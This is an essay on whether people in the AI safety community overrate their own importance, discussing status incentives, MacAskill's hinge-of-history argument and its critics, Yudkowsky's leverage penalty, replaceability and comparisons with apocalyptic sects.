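Getting into AI safety is hard, and people who succeed can feel that this confirms their importance. Many of the fellowships that train newcomers accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and those who get in then hear that people like them are the scarcest resource. Leaders of the field who met at an invitation-only summit in early 2026 broadly agreed that a shortage of talent, rather than money, was holding AI safety back. This may well be true, especially for experienced managers and mentors, but a 23-year-old who has just won a fellowship will probably take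 it as a sign of their own importance.

An AI safety grant is decent evidence that a knowledgeable person thinks the applicant is competent. It is much weaker evidence that the worry behind the work is correct, because nearly all of the few dozen people who make these grants already share that worry.

Attention from officials is better evidence, at least of influence. Sun visited Washington in February and March 2026 and noticed the mood change between the two trips. She told 80,000 Hours that congressional staff kept saying their bosses wanted to do something about AI but were still learning what to do, and that there were more politicians looking for ideas than good ideas to give them. An adviser who can supply a good idea may end up with far more than an equal share of influence. But that doesn't make the idea right, and if the official learned about the danger from the adviser's colleagues,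 the official's concern isn't independent evidence of it.

The press sometimes adds to the impression that very few people work on AI safety. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column, suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Olson meant this as a criticism of the companies, whose safety staffing she had roughly estimated. No airliner in service could seat the wider field, whether it numbers 1,100 people or several thousand. But a safety researcher who reads the column learns that an outsider also thinks hardly anyone else is working on the problem.

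### Heroic responsibility

The community also has a moral ideal that makes it hard to live by modest estimates of one's own importance. It is called "heroic responsibility", a phrase from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the novel that Yudkowsky published online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. In the novel, Hermione thinks she has done her part to protect other pupils from bullies once she tells a teacher. Harry disagrees and says that for a hero, "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". In his view, following the rules or trying your best is no excuse, and the job is finished only when the other pupils are safe.

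This attitude is useful in some situations. An engineer who reports a cracked bridge and hears nothing should probably follow up. It also counters the tendency of people in a crowd to assume that somebody else will call an ambulance. But it was a rule for action, not a measure of how much power a person has. Someone can behave as if the whole problem were theirs while knowing that their share is 1 in 110,000. That must be hard to keep up for years, and it is tempting to resolve the tension by deciding that one's share is larger.

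The ideal also sets no limit on how much a person should do. Hermione's problem was a few bullies in one school, and she could tell whether she had solved it. A person who takes heroic responsibility for AI can't finish the job and will rarely know whether a given action helped. The novel itself shows some of Harry's grand plans going badly wrong.

One former member described in a forum discussion how this affected them. They were already working on AI risk, but felt this fell short of heroic responsibility because they weren't taking on the whole problem. People around them encouraged them to take on more. They then felt terrible about accepting a responsibility they couldn't fulfil, and feared that some blog posts they had written criticising rationalists might lead to the world's destruction. They came to think of themselves as evil, partly because horrible things kept happening. Looking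 back, they thought they had overestimated their control over other people, though they also suspected that their own personality played a part.

People who never get that far face another kind of strain. A researcher who has also helped newcomers into the field describes a "grey zone" after the introductory courses. Organisers had given some students the impression that a series of courses would make them safety researchers, but becoming one was much harder. A few gave up on the field. The researcher saw this two or three years ago and, after talking to recent students, thinks it still happens.

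These vivid accounts come from a handful of people, so they are weak evidence of how common such distress is. Medical students and doctoral students have breakdowns too, but the guilt in this community seems particular in that people feel responsible for the end of the world. A struggling doctoral student in history may feel like a failure, but is unlikely to feel that responsibility.

### The need to matter

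*Significance-Quest Theory* (2022), by the social psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues, might explain some of the attraction of seeing oneself as pivotal. It starts from the idea that everyone needs to feel worthy and to matter in the eyes of people they respect. This need grows stronger when someone is humiliated, fails, or sees a chance to gain significance. The person then learns from a narrative how to meet the need, and a network of other people endorses the narrative and rewards those who act on it.

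The theory is easy to apply to AI safety, where the narrative is that a few people may be able to prevent extinction, and the network is the forums, fellowships and group houses. A clever student who feels unimportant would find much of this appealing. The theory would also predict trouble in the "grey zone", where people hear that the world needs them and are then repeatedly rejected.

But researchers have tested the theory mainly on political extremists. Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski, in *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism* (2017), examined 1,496 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States. Those who had suffered economic or social losses of significance were more likely to have used violence, as were those with radicalised friends. Webber and colleagues, in *The Road to Extremism* (2018), surveyed imprisoned militants in the Philippines and Sri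 Lanka and ran experiments on American samples. They found that people who felt humiliated wanted more certainty, and that people who wanted more certainty tended to hold more extreme views.

None of these samples resembles the staff of an AI safety non-profit. Most of the field evidence also comes from people who had already joined an extreme cause, so it can't show how many humiliated people never joined one. The need for significance is universal under this theory, so the theory applies just as well to cancer researchers, who also like to feel that their work matters and are right that it does. At most, the theory gives a reason to expect that the idea of being pivotal will appeal to people more than the evidence for it warrants.

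### What earns esteem in the safety community

Other people's respect can meet a need to matter, so it makes a difference what the community respects. It clearly respects being early. Qureshi says that 80,000 Hours has argued since 2016 that AI could be catastrophic, and the charity's guide mentions that it recommended work on pandemics long before COVID-19. It is fair to cite a record of being right early, but if people gain esteem for having worried first, they have a reason to give warnings before there is enough evidence. Dated forum posts help because readers can also look up early warnings about harms that didn't happen.

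Inside knowledge also brings status. Aschenbrenner's "few hundred people" who realise what is coming are an elite defined by what they know. People can gain this kind of esteem by hinting at unreleased models and private conversations, which outsiders can't check. A job at a leading company provides such knowledge as well as pay. It probably also favours the belief that AI is dangerous enough to need careful people but not so dangerous that they should refuse to build it.

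Reputation on the forums is easier to document because LessWrong displays it as a score. Votes from users with high scores count for more, so writers have a reason to please established readers. This should reduce crude exaggeration, because those readers like careful reasoning and explicit uncertainty, and a well-argued dissent can score very well. It is less clear that it corrects assumptions that nearly all established readers share.

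Some people in the field think status affects its conclusions. At the 2026 summit, the organisers asked attendees where the community should put more effort, and 43 of the 59 whose answers they published wanted more work on people using AI to seize power. A critic in the field objected that the organisers' reading list had included widely read memos by high-status people promoting this priority. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were featured prominently, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. The survey can't show whether attendees were persuaded by the arguments or deferred to the people making them.

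Other claims about status are only impressions. One person with several years' experience in the field described a culture that looks up to people who "feel the AGI", but admitted to writing from "vibes". In this account, members tend to assume that doubters haven't engaged with the arguments, reason badly or are trying to cope. A commenter replied that the wider safety field is much more cautious and also worries about war, inequality and climate change. The writer agreed that the description applied only to the effective altruist part of the field. If the description is accurate there, members who privately expect slow progress have a reason to keep quiet.

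### "Doomer" as an insult

In much of Silicon Valley, by contrast, "doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to end in disaster, has become one of the lowest-status labels a person can have, according to Sun. She is talking mainly about start-ups and venture capital, which still make up most of the tech industry. People in those circles believe that technology made the world rich, and they see a doomer as a pessimist with no initiative who would have blocked the Industrial Revolution.

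The label has less force inside the AI companies, where many people share the worry. Safety researchers there may face some mockery from Marc Andreessen, but not from their colleagues. Sun notes that some of the scientists behind the biggest breakthroughs, such as Geoffrey Hinton, are also among the most alarmed, which gives technical safety work considerable prestige among researchers. AI developers can therefore gain their peers' respect by making models more capable or by making them safer.

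Start-ups can also gain attention by sounding reckless. Sun calls this "vice signalling", the opposite of advertising one's virtue. Her examples are Mechanize, whose stated aim is to automate all human labour, and Cluely, which used the slogan "Cheat on everything". Sun thinks such statements make founders look cool to other young founders, and she has spent enough time in the scene for her view to carry some weight. But provocation is also cheap advertising, so we can infer little about a founder's beliefs from a shocking slogan.

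Sun thinks the main effect is on careers, because young people who learn that caution is embarrassing may never go into safety work. She has no figures for this, and applications to safety fellowships have risen steeply, so any deterrent can't be very strong overall. It could still matter among would-be founders, who are less likely to apply for a fellowship anyway.

The label has a different effect in politics. Sun says that Andreessen and the investor David Sacks have tied AI safety to "woke" regulation in the minds of many American conservatives, so a Republican staff member who takes the risk of extinction seriously risks sounding like an opponent. In the media, Sun says, believing in existential risk is rather low status, and her editors almost always ask whether a claim about AI's abilities is just marketing.

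This should affect what people say in public. A forum regular has a reason to sound more worried than they are, and a start-up founder seeking investment has a reason to sound less worried. Neither has much reason to say that AI will be a fairly ordinary technology. The founder who promises to replace all human labour and the researcher who fears extinction disagree about nearly everything else, but both gain esteem from the idea that AI is about to change the world. Their agreement on that point is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is. Of the groups discussed here, journalists are the main one whose peers reward them for saying that AI is all hype.

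Opinions about AI risk are more informative when they go against the prevailing view in the speaker's community. A venture capitalist who admits to being frightened of AI, or a LessWrong regular who thinks the risk is tiny, is probably sincere, though either could still be wrong.

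## How unlikely is it that anyone holds such a position?

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, disagreed with the prevailing view in his community about how likely it is that this is the most influential time ever. In a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he guessed that many longtermists he knew would put the chance above 30 per cent. He put it at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and a year later he published a full case against the idea, which is known as the hinge of history hypothesis.

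The phrase comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011, "We live during the hinge of history." Parfit barely argued for this, so MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, looks for views that would support it and finds two. The first is that we live in a "time of perils", when we can destroy ourselves but aren't yet wise enough to be safe. This period also has to end, because if the risk of extinction stayed high for ever, humanity wouldn't have a long future to protect. The second is that someone will soon be able to lock in their values. On this view, whoever controls the first superintelligent AI, or the AI itself, could decide what happens for the rest of time.

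### What counts as influential

MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as how much good a person could expect to do by spending a unit of resources then, rather than investing it. He chose this definition because he wanted to know whether donors should give now or save. Money that earns 5 per cent a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a donor who cares about the very long run needs a strong reason to spend it today, such as living at the most influential time.

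Being influential in this sense requires knowledge as well as opportunity. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who lived at a pivotal time and could have shaped the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it. Influence also varies between people who live at the same time. A farmer in the Central African Republic can do very little about AI, however critical the decade, so MacAskill suggests measuring influence for a particular person at a particular time. He tests the claim that "we" are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

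### The argument from random sampling

His main argument begins with the number of people who may live in the future. If a tenth of today's population lives on Earth in each century for another billion years, about ten thousand trillion people are still to come. If humanity also settles 0.1 per cent of the stars in the Milky Way in the same way, the total is about a trillion trillion.

MacAskill then asks what you should believe before looking at any evidence about your own time. He uses the self-sampling assumption, a principle from Nick Bostrom, which tells you to reason as if you were a random pick from everyone who ever lives. By this rule, a Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland. The chance of being among the million most influential people is:

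10^6 ÷ 10^24 = 10^-18, or one in a million trillion

That is about as likely as being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. Even if only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is one in 100 million.

Unlikely things happen all the time, so improbability alone is not enough reason to doubt a claim. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet you rightly believe the order you see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, you suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when an alternative explanation like this is reasonably likely. He thinks it is fishy to conclude that you are among the most influential people ever, because people often reason badly about such things and could easily reach that conclusion by mistake.

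Finally, MacAskill asked how strong the evidence would have to be. A Bayes factor measures how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance gives a factor of about 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. The arguments about AI were informal and few outsiders had examined them closely, so he saw no reason to give them much more weight than a good trial. In the 2019 post he gave them a factor of about 100, guessing that people in one century out of a hundred would have had equally good reasons to think their own time decisive.

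### What a short future does to the odds

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at the same Oxford institute, thinks this argument addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit called the present a hinge because humanity might not survive it. But MacAskill assumes that a vast number of people will live after us, so his version of the claim presupposes that humanity survives. In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), Mogensen points out that if we knew this version were true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

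An obvious repair is to say only that the expected number of future people is vast, which leaves room for extinction. But dividing one by that expected number would understate the chance of holding such a position. Suppose you are going to a party that will have either 10 guests or 1,000, with equal probability, and each guest is equally likely to be the host's favourite. The average number of guests is 505, but your chance of being the favourite is half of 1 in 10 plus half of 1 in 1,000, or about 1 in 20, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the party is small.

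Mogensen applies the same reasoning to humanity. Let N be the number of people in the running, in millions. If N were known to be n, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/n. Since N is uncertain, we have to average over its possible values:

chance = sum over n of (probability that N = n) × 1/n = E(1/N)

Here E means the expected, or average, value. The result can be very different from 1/E(N). In Mogensen's example, there is a 10 per cent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. Suppose that the other 90 per cent goes to a future of a trillion trillion people. Then:

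E(1/N) = 0.1 × 1/7,700 + 0.9 × 1/10^18 ≈ 0.000013

The correct prior is about 1 in 77,000, which is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than 1/E(N), at about 10^-18. If humanity dies out soon, we have very few rivals for influence, so being in the top million is not very remarkable. Even a modest chance of a short future therefore adds more to the prior than a long future does.

The mathematics is right, but it supports the hinge hypothesis less than the thirteen orders of magnitude suggest. Practically all of the increase comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. If humanity survives for a billion years, the prior chance that today's people were among the most influential is as tiny as before. MacAskill's original number therefore still applies for anyone who thinks that we will probably survive and that our descendants will owe this to us. MacAskill had already made much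 the same clarification in March 2020. He admitted that he had stated his prior badly and explained that he was arguing against the combined claim that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead.

Even with Mogensen's figure of 1 in 77,000, the claim needs good evidence. Raising that probability to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 8,500, far more than the 100 MacAskill allowed, but a person could conceivably have evidence that strong.

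### Does influence grow with knowledge?

MacAskill has a second argument that doesn't depend on any prior. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural. They didn't know of most threats to humanity's survival and could have done nothing about them, so they would have done more good by leaving their money to us. MacAskill thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of someone in 1920 or 1970. For example, scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s. If growing knowledge is why influence has grown, and knowledge continues to grow, the most influential people will probably live after us.

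Mogensen replies that this isn't much of a trend. MacAskill compares the present with several earlier dates, but says little about whether people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200. He mainly claims that we are more influential than everyone before us, and by his own sampling rule that claim should have a low prior.

Calling earlier people less influential is also odd, since they shaped everyone who came later. MacAskill can do so only because he leaves out the good people do by investing, and Mogensen can't tell how MacAskill decides what counts as investing. Recruiting more altruists counts, but shaping a society's values through its religion apparently doesn't. If investing meant any spending for the sake of the distant future, it would include nearly all work to prevent extinction.

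For a donor, the most important objection is that MacAskill makes the wrong comparison. A donor chooses today between spending and saving, so if the good that each can do has risen at the same rate, the upward trend is no reason to save.

MacAskill's conclusion also doesn't settle what anyone should do about AI. Better knowledge in 2200 will be useless if nobody is alive to apply it. MacAskill knows this, but he treats the yearly risk of extinction as a separate reason to act soon, not as part of influence. So a person could accept everything he says about influence and still have good reason to work on AI now.

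### How much evidence does a person need?

Yudkowsky considered a similar problem for individuals six years earlier in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), which grew out of a puzzle he calls Pascal's mugging. A stranger in an alley asks for five dollars and promises to use magical powers to save an unimaginable number of lives. You think he is lying, but he can keep raising the number until even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify paying.

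The economist Robin Hanson suggested a way out, which Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty. Very few people can be in a unique position to decide what happens to a great many others. If one person holds the fate of 10 billion, then before seeing any evidence you should put the chance that you are that person, rather than one of the 10 billion, at about 1 in 10 billion. This chance falls in proportion to the number of people the stranger says your decision will affect.

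Bits measure how much evidence is needed to overcome this improbability. Each bit doubles the odds, so ten bits multiply them by about 1,000 and 33 bits by about 8.6 billion. A claim to have power over 10 billion lives therefore needs about 33 bits of evidence to be roughly as likely true as false.

Ordinary life can supply 33 bits of evidence. Anyone who flips a coin 33 times and writes down the results has good reason to believe that a particular sequence came up, even though its chance was 1 in 8.6 billion. Or, using invented numbers, suppose a woman remembers being elected president of the United States. If one in a million people who aren't president has such a memory, hers provides about 20 bits. If newspapers, officials and foreign leaders also treat her as president, which would happen to only one in 10,000 people with that false memory, she gains about 13 more, for a total of 33.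 A second day in office should add enough evidence to settle the matter.

The later evidence counts only if it doesn't depend on the earlier evidence. If she is imagining the newspapers too, she is still at 20 bits. People who believe they are pivotal for AI often have this problem. They can be certain of who they are and where they work, but they need evidence that their work affects the outcome. Agreement from colleagues who have read the same essays adds few bits, because those colleagues would probably agree whether or not the belief was true.

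Yudkowsky used the penalty to make a more hopeful point. He supposed, very loosely, that the universe within our reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that the fate of all that life depends on the 100 billion or so humans who have lived so far. The prior chance of being one of those humans is around 10^-68, so believing you are one takes about 226 bits of evidence. You get that evidence by looking around the room, because almost none of the later beings would see a room like yours. By his figures, it takes only another 23 bits to believe you are one of the 10,000 people who contribute most to saving the galaxies.

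This answers much of the sampling argument. The chance is one in a million trillion only for someone who doesn't know whether they live on Earth in 2026 or near a distant star a billion years later, and we do know. MacAskill agrees that living early and on a single planet should move us a long way from the prior, partly because we have an unusually large share of all resources. But he thinks humanity may stay mostly on Earth for tens of thousands of years, in which case people in hundreds of later centuries will be as well placed as we are.

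MacAskill's and Yudkowsky's views on self-doubt are harder to reconcile. MacAskill thinks that anyone who seems to be among the most influential people ever should suspect a mistake. Yudkowsky refuses to count himself among the large class of deluded people who think they are important, because no further evidence could then show that he isn't one. He is right that a doubt is useless if no evidence could remove it, but success at predictions that outsiders can check can remove this one. Deluded people can feel certain, write long arguments and find friends who agree, but they would usually do badly at such predictions.

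The penalty also lets us compare grand and modest claims. The earlier estimate gave an average member of the safety community a 1 in 110,000 chance of making the difference for 8 billion people. Believing that takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 73,000, or 16 bits, which is roughly half as many bits as it takes to believe that everything depends on you. The factor equals the number of lives the person expects to save, because the penalty is meant to require evidence in proportion to that number. Yudkowsky thought it was probably a bad idea to apply the rule to real charities, so we shouldn't take the numbers too literally.

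### Is this century already strange?

Holden Karnofsky discussed priors in 2021 and put the chance that this is the most important century at 15 to 30 per cent. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, there will be tens of millions of centuries, so the prior probability for any one of them is below 1 in 10 million.

Karnofsky thought this starting point was much too low, because if humanity ever spreads across the galaxy, it may well do so fairly soon on that timescale. If there is a 10 per cent chance that this happens within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most for how it happens. This prior is still more than a hundred times lower than his estimate.

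Karnofsky narrowed the gap by pointing out that this century looks unusual even before anyone examines AI in detail. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. AI research began only in the 1950s, so the coming decades will contain a large share of all the work ever done on it. An Open Philanthropy report based on little more than this history of research put the chance of AGI at 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100, figures only a little lower than his own.

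He also distrusted any reasoning that would reliably lead people in the most important century to conclude that they live in a different one. The worry is reasonable, but a rule that is wrong about one century and right about ten million others is still very accurate. Because that one error could be disastrous, even a low probability of living in the most important century is a good reason to take precautions, but the potential for disaster doesn't make that probability any higher.

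One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Karnofsky never defined importance clearly enough to compare two centuries. The critic also thought Karnofsky treated the strangeness of the present as a reason to believe unlikely things in general. For example, Karnofsky cited rapid economic growth without showing that a fast-growing century is more likely to produce transformative AI. Karnofsky had also said that his view was much the same, "in the scheme of things", as the view that humanity will take 100,000 years to reach the stars. The two may be similar on the scale of the galaxy's history, but that is an odd defence of a claim about this century.

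MacAskill supplies the step that the critic found missing. If the future depends on how people handle a few critical inventions, a period of fast technological progress is more likely to contain one. He considers this the best argument for the hinge hypothesis, but shows that it proves little about the present in particular. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of high growth, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that it falls in the same 10,000 years as us. Spread evenly over those 100 centuries, that is 0.1 per cent each.

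Karnofsky's adjusted prior was also about 0.1 per cent, and so was the bottom of MacAskill's range in 2019. Both men were guessing and knew each other's arguments, so the agreement is only rough. But it suggests that general facts about growth and our early place in history support a chance of around 0.1 per cent that this is the most important century. Anyone who puts the chance much higher is relying on evidence about AI itself.

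### Why MacAskill changed his mind

By 2025 MacAskill thought this evidence was strong. He told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. He took even more seriously an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI abilities, followed soon by rapid technological change. He had moved to Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for this.

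One of MacAskill's two reasons was that he had been informally comparing two ways of predicting. People who take the "outside view" expect broad trends to continue and doubt that any moment is special. People who take the "inside view" reason from causes, as some did in early 2020 when they saw that an exponentially growing epidemic would soon change daily life everywhere. MacAskill thought that certain people in his community who took the inside view had been right about COVID-19, the timing of the vaccine, solar power and AI.

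His other reason was that the evidence about AI had improved. Models were doing fairly well on tests of machine learning research, the skill they would need to speed up their own development. Researchers had documented how fast computing power and efficiency were growing. Investment was also taking AI from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once. He therefore expected faster progress over the next five to ten years than in any other decade.

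The point about investment is the best answer to his earlier position. It explains why these years in particular should stand out, whereas the older argument from growth applied equally to any century in a long period of growth. The comparison of predictions is weaker. He admitted that he wished he had done it more formally, and it is easier to remember when clever friends were right than when they were wrong. He also said that superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions, didn't share many of his new views. Besides, people who forecast solar power well have shown that they can follow a trend, but not that they can tell which decisions will still matter in a thousand years.

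In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people would then face a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse, for example about new weapons or the treatment of digital minds. The lasting effects of these decisions could make the period pivotal, which fast progress alone wouldn't do. If so much change falls in one decade, it makes little sense to treat every century as equally likely to be the pivotal one. But this reply depends on the intelligence explosion happening, so it isn't evidence that the explosion will happen.

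MacAskill still sees some case for waiting. In *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, a Forethought podcast from October 2026, he and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed why it could be valuable to spend charitable money on AI labour during the intelligence explosion. Donors still have to choose between giving now and giving later, but "later" may now mean a few years instead of a few centuries. The most influential people may then be those who have money or authority when the explosion comes, and today's researchers may not be among them.

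### From the time to the person

However critical the next ten years are, nearly all of the eight billion people alive then will be in the position of MacAskill's farmer. A job at a leading AI company is real evidence that someone is better placed. Suppose that 10,000 people work at these companies and that one of them will make a decision on which everything depends. The job then raises an employee's chance of being that person from 1 in 8 billion to 1 in 10,000, which provides about 20 of the 33 bits. But there may be no such employee, because the outcome could depend on thousands of small decisions, on a president, or on a technical fact that nobody can change. If there is only a one in ten chance that a single employee is decisive, each employee's chance falls to 1 in 100,000, close to the equal share for members of the safety community.

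A job at an AI company shows that the company thinks the employee is good at the work, and it gives them knowledge and contacts that outsiders lack. It is much weaker evidence that the company will matter in the end. Clark describes powerful AI as the work of "a variety of actors in a variety of countries", and the more actors there are, the less likely any one of them is to be decisive. Within a company, a person who can stop the release of a dangerous model has far more evidence of being pivotal than someone who sells subscriptions.

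Employees, like companies, make a difference only to the extent that their replacements would do worse. Suppose a safety researcher's work saves 73,000 lives, the equal share, and the runner-up for the job would have done 90 per cent as well. If the runner-up leaves the field, hiring the researcher saves only about 7,300 more lives than hiring the runner-up would have.

But the runner-up may find other safety work instead of leaving the field. If they do half as much good there as the researcher does, the field gains 60 per cent of a researcher, or about 44,000 lives. Replaceability is therefore a much stronger objection to someone's claim to be pivotal when there are too few jobs than when there are too few good people. It applies strongly to newcomers, since fellowships reject many applicants, some of whom must be nearly as good as the people who get in. It applies less to experienced managers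 and mentors, who are in short supply.

Replaceability also means that a large contribution may only change when a discovery is made. If a rival would have made the same discovery six months later, the first discoverer has brought it forward by six months, which in most sciences would hardly matter to the long-run future. It could matter a great deal in AI if a safety method is ready just before the model it is needed for, though the discoverer will seldom know in advance that the timing is so close.

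People are hardest to replace when they do something others in their position wouldn't, such as refusing to release a profitable model or reporting a danger their colleagues would rather ignore. Many who join AI companies believe they would act this way and the next candidate wouldn't. They may be right, but they rarely know who the next candidate would be, and they haven't yet had to make the choice themselves.

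The work can still be worth doing for people who probably aren't pivotal. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares it with aviation safety. An engine failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, so a pilot who skipped the training for it would very likely never have such a crash. Most people still admire pilots who practise, and pilots can take the training seriously without thinking the future of aviation depends on them.

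## Have earlier groups believed the same, and were they right?

Critics of the AI communities often compare them with apocalyptic sects, which have repeatedly predicted the end of the world and always been wrong. Members prefer a comparison with the physicists behind the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner, for example, wrote that the few hundred people he was describing might go down in history like Leo Szilard, Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller, or might be an odd footnote.

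### The comparison with religion

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the religion scholar Robert Geraci identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation of living there in purified bodies. He found the same pattern in popular science books on robotics and AI, whose writers disliked the limits of bodily life and hoped technology would free them. Most welcomed the change, so the comparison fits AI enthusiasts better than people who warn about AI.

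Gebru and Torres apply the comparison to both communities. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres regards extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits. According to Anuja Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the seven share four things: a history and membership, an eschatology (beliefs about the final fate of humanity), discriminatory attitudes that go back to eugenics, and great influence through rich backers.

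Torres had already described the religious parallels in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Transhumanists hope for eternal life, and those who die too soon can have their bodies frozen in the hope of resurrection. In this comparison, heaven is a civilisation among the stars, and superintelligent AI is either the god who creates it or a demon who destroys us. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres adds that the singularity resembles the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to carry believers up to heaven.

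Torres also notices that many members think they are saving the world. Luke Muehlhauser, who once worked with Yudkowsky, clearly claimed that one group is pivotal when he wrote that the world "must be saved by mathematicians, computer scientists, and philosophers". Torres's other evidence, the grand names of organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute, is weaker, because plenty of ordinary charities have grand names too.

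After leaving evangelical Christianity, Torres took up transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole", and later left that too. This makes Torres well informed about transhumanism, but perhaps also inclined to assume that other people joined for the same reason.

Others object to the "TESCREAL" label itself. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that it is polemical and ignores strands in the history of AI that don't fit. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether it is informative. Torres counts anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies as a "TESCREAList", which puts Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, in the same category as Altman, who is trying to build it. An outsider therefore can't tell from the label what a person wants to do about AI. Torres replies that these are disagreements within a group whose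 members all want to colonise space. Brennan, who is a rationalist, partly agrees, and compares the disagreements to the hostility between different kinds of Lutheran.

The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) objects to the argument from eugenics because eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century, so a connection with it is too common to discredit any one movement. For example, Francis Galton and Karl Pearson were leading eugenicists who also developed the correlation coefficient, which statisticians still use.

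### Apocalypse and extinction

Thomas Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, accepts that these debates echo religious ideas. He is a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, and has written a history of the idea of human extinction. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham worried about a God with unlimited power whose will need not match human ideas of goodness, much as AI researchers worry about a superintelligence that doesn't share our values. But Moynihan argues that extinction differs from apocalypse because it leaves nobody in the universe to care about morality, whereas an apocalypse completes the universe's moral order.

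Apocalyptic prophets usually promise that the faithful will be safe, whereas Yudkowsky expects AI to kill his own readers along with everyone else, so it is hard to see comfort as a reason to believe him. Still, many people in the community also expect something like paradise if AI goes well, and the idea that a few people could determine which outcome happens could be very appealing.

Moynihan draws on a dispute between two German philosophers. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was Christian prophecy in disguise, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a reasonable new idea, but that people had stretched it to answer questions religion had taught them to ask, such as what history is for. People may be stretching claims about AI in a similar way. "Advanced AI could kill a great many people" is an ordinary claim about a technology.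 Amodei's talk of a "final challenge" goes well beyond that claim, and a reader can take the warning seriously without accepting that AI has such cosmic significance.

### What happens when a prophecy fails?

If the AI communities are like sects, one might expect failed forecasts to make their members more fervent. This expectation comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book describes Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens had warned her of a devastating flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. The psychologists and their paid observers posed as believers to join the group.

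When neither the saucers nor the flood arrived, Martin announced that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity then began eagerly seeking converts. The psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with the facts. People who had given up too much to admit a mistake could ease the discomfort by persuading others.

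Much of this account now looks false. Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared it with newly unsealed notes in Festinger's papers. The group had been seeking converts for months before the flood was due, with press releases, magazine articles and plans for a book. When the flood didn't come, the group broke up. Martin soon told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and the 24 volumes of her later teachings neither describe nor defend the prophecy.

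The researchers had also influenced events. Riecken, whom the group revered as "Brother Henry", mocked Martin's first explanation for the missing saucers and walked out. When he came back and said his doubts were gone, Martin brightened and wrote the message about the light. Another observer pretended to receive psychic messages from aliens.

Kelly cites studies of other groups, including Pentecostals and Jehovah's Witnesses, in which a failed prophecy did not produce a burst of recruiting and often harmed the group. Some scholars had concluded that sects usually survive such failures, but their samples favoured survivors because collapsed sects are harder to find and study.

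In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas argues that this critique is too narrow because Kelly concentrates on recruiting and neglects how Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general. He also thinks the study's flaws don't invalidate the concept of cognitive dissonance. That seems right, since psychologists have tested the concept in many laboratory experiments.

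Someone whose predicted date for AGI passes may likewise drop the date and keep the worldview, but the 1956 book gives no good reason to expect that person to become a fanatic. Rationalists have relied on the book too. In *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong discussion of Kelly's article, a commenter noted that Yudkowsky had used the book as a source for an essay on group beliefs. The commenter also found it ironic that the psychologists had made a bold prediction, seen it fail, and still won many converts.

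### Violence at the edges

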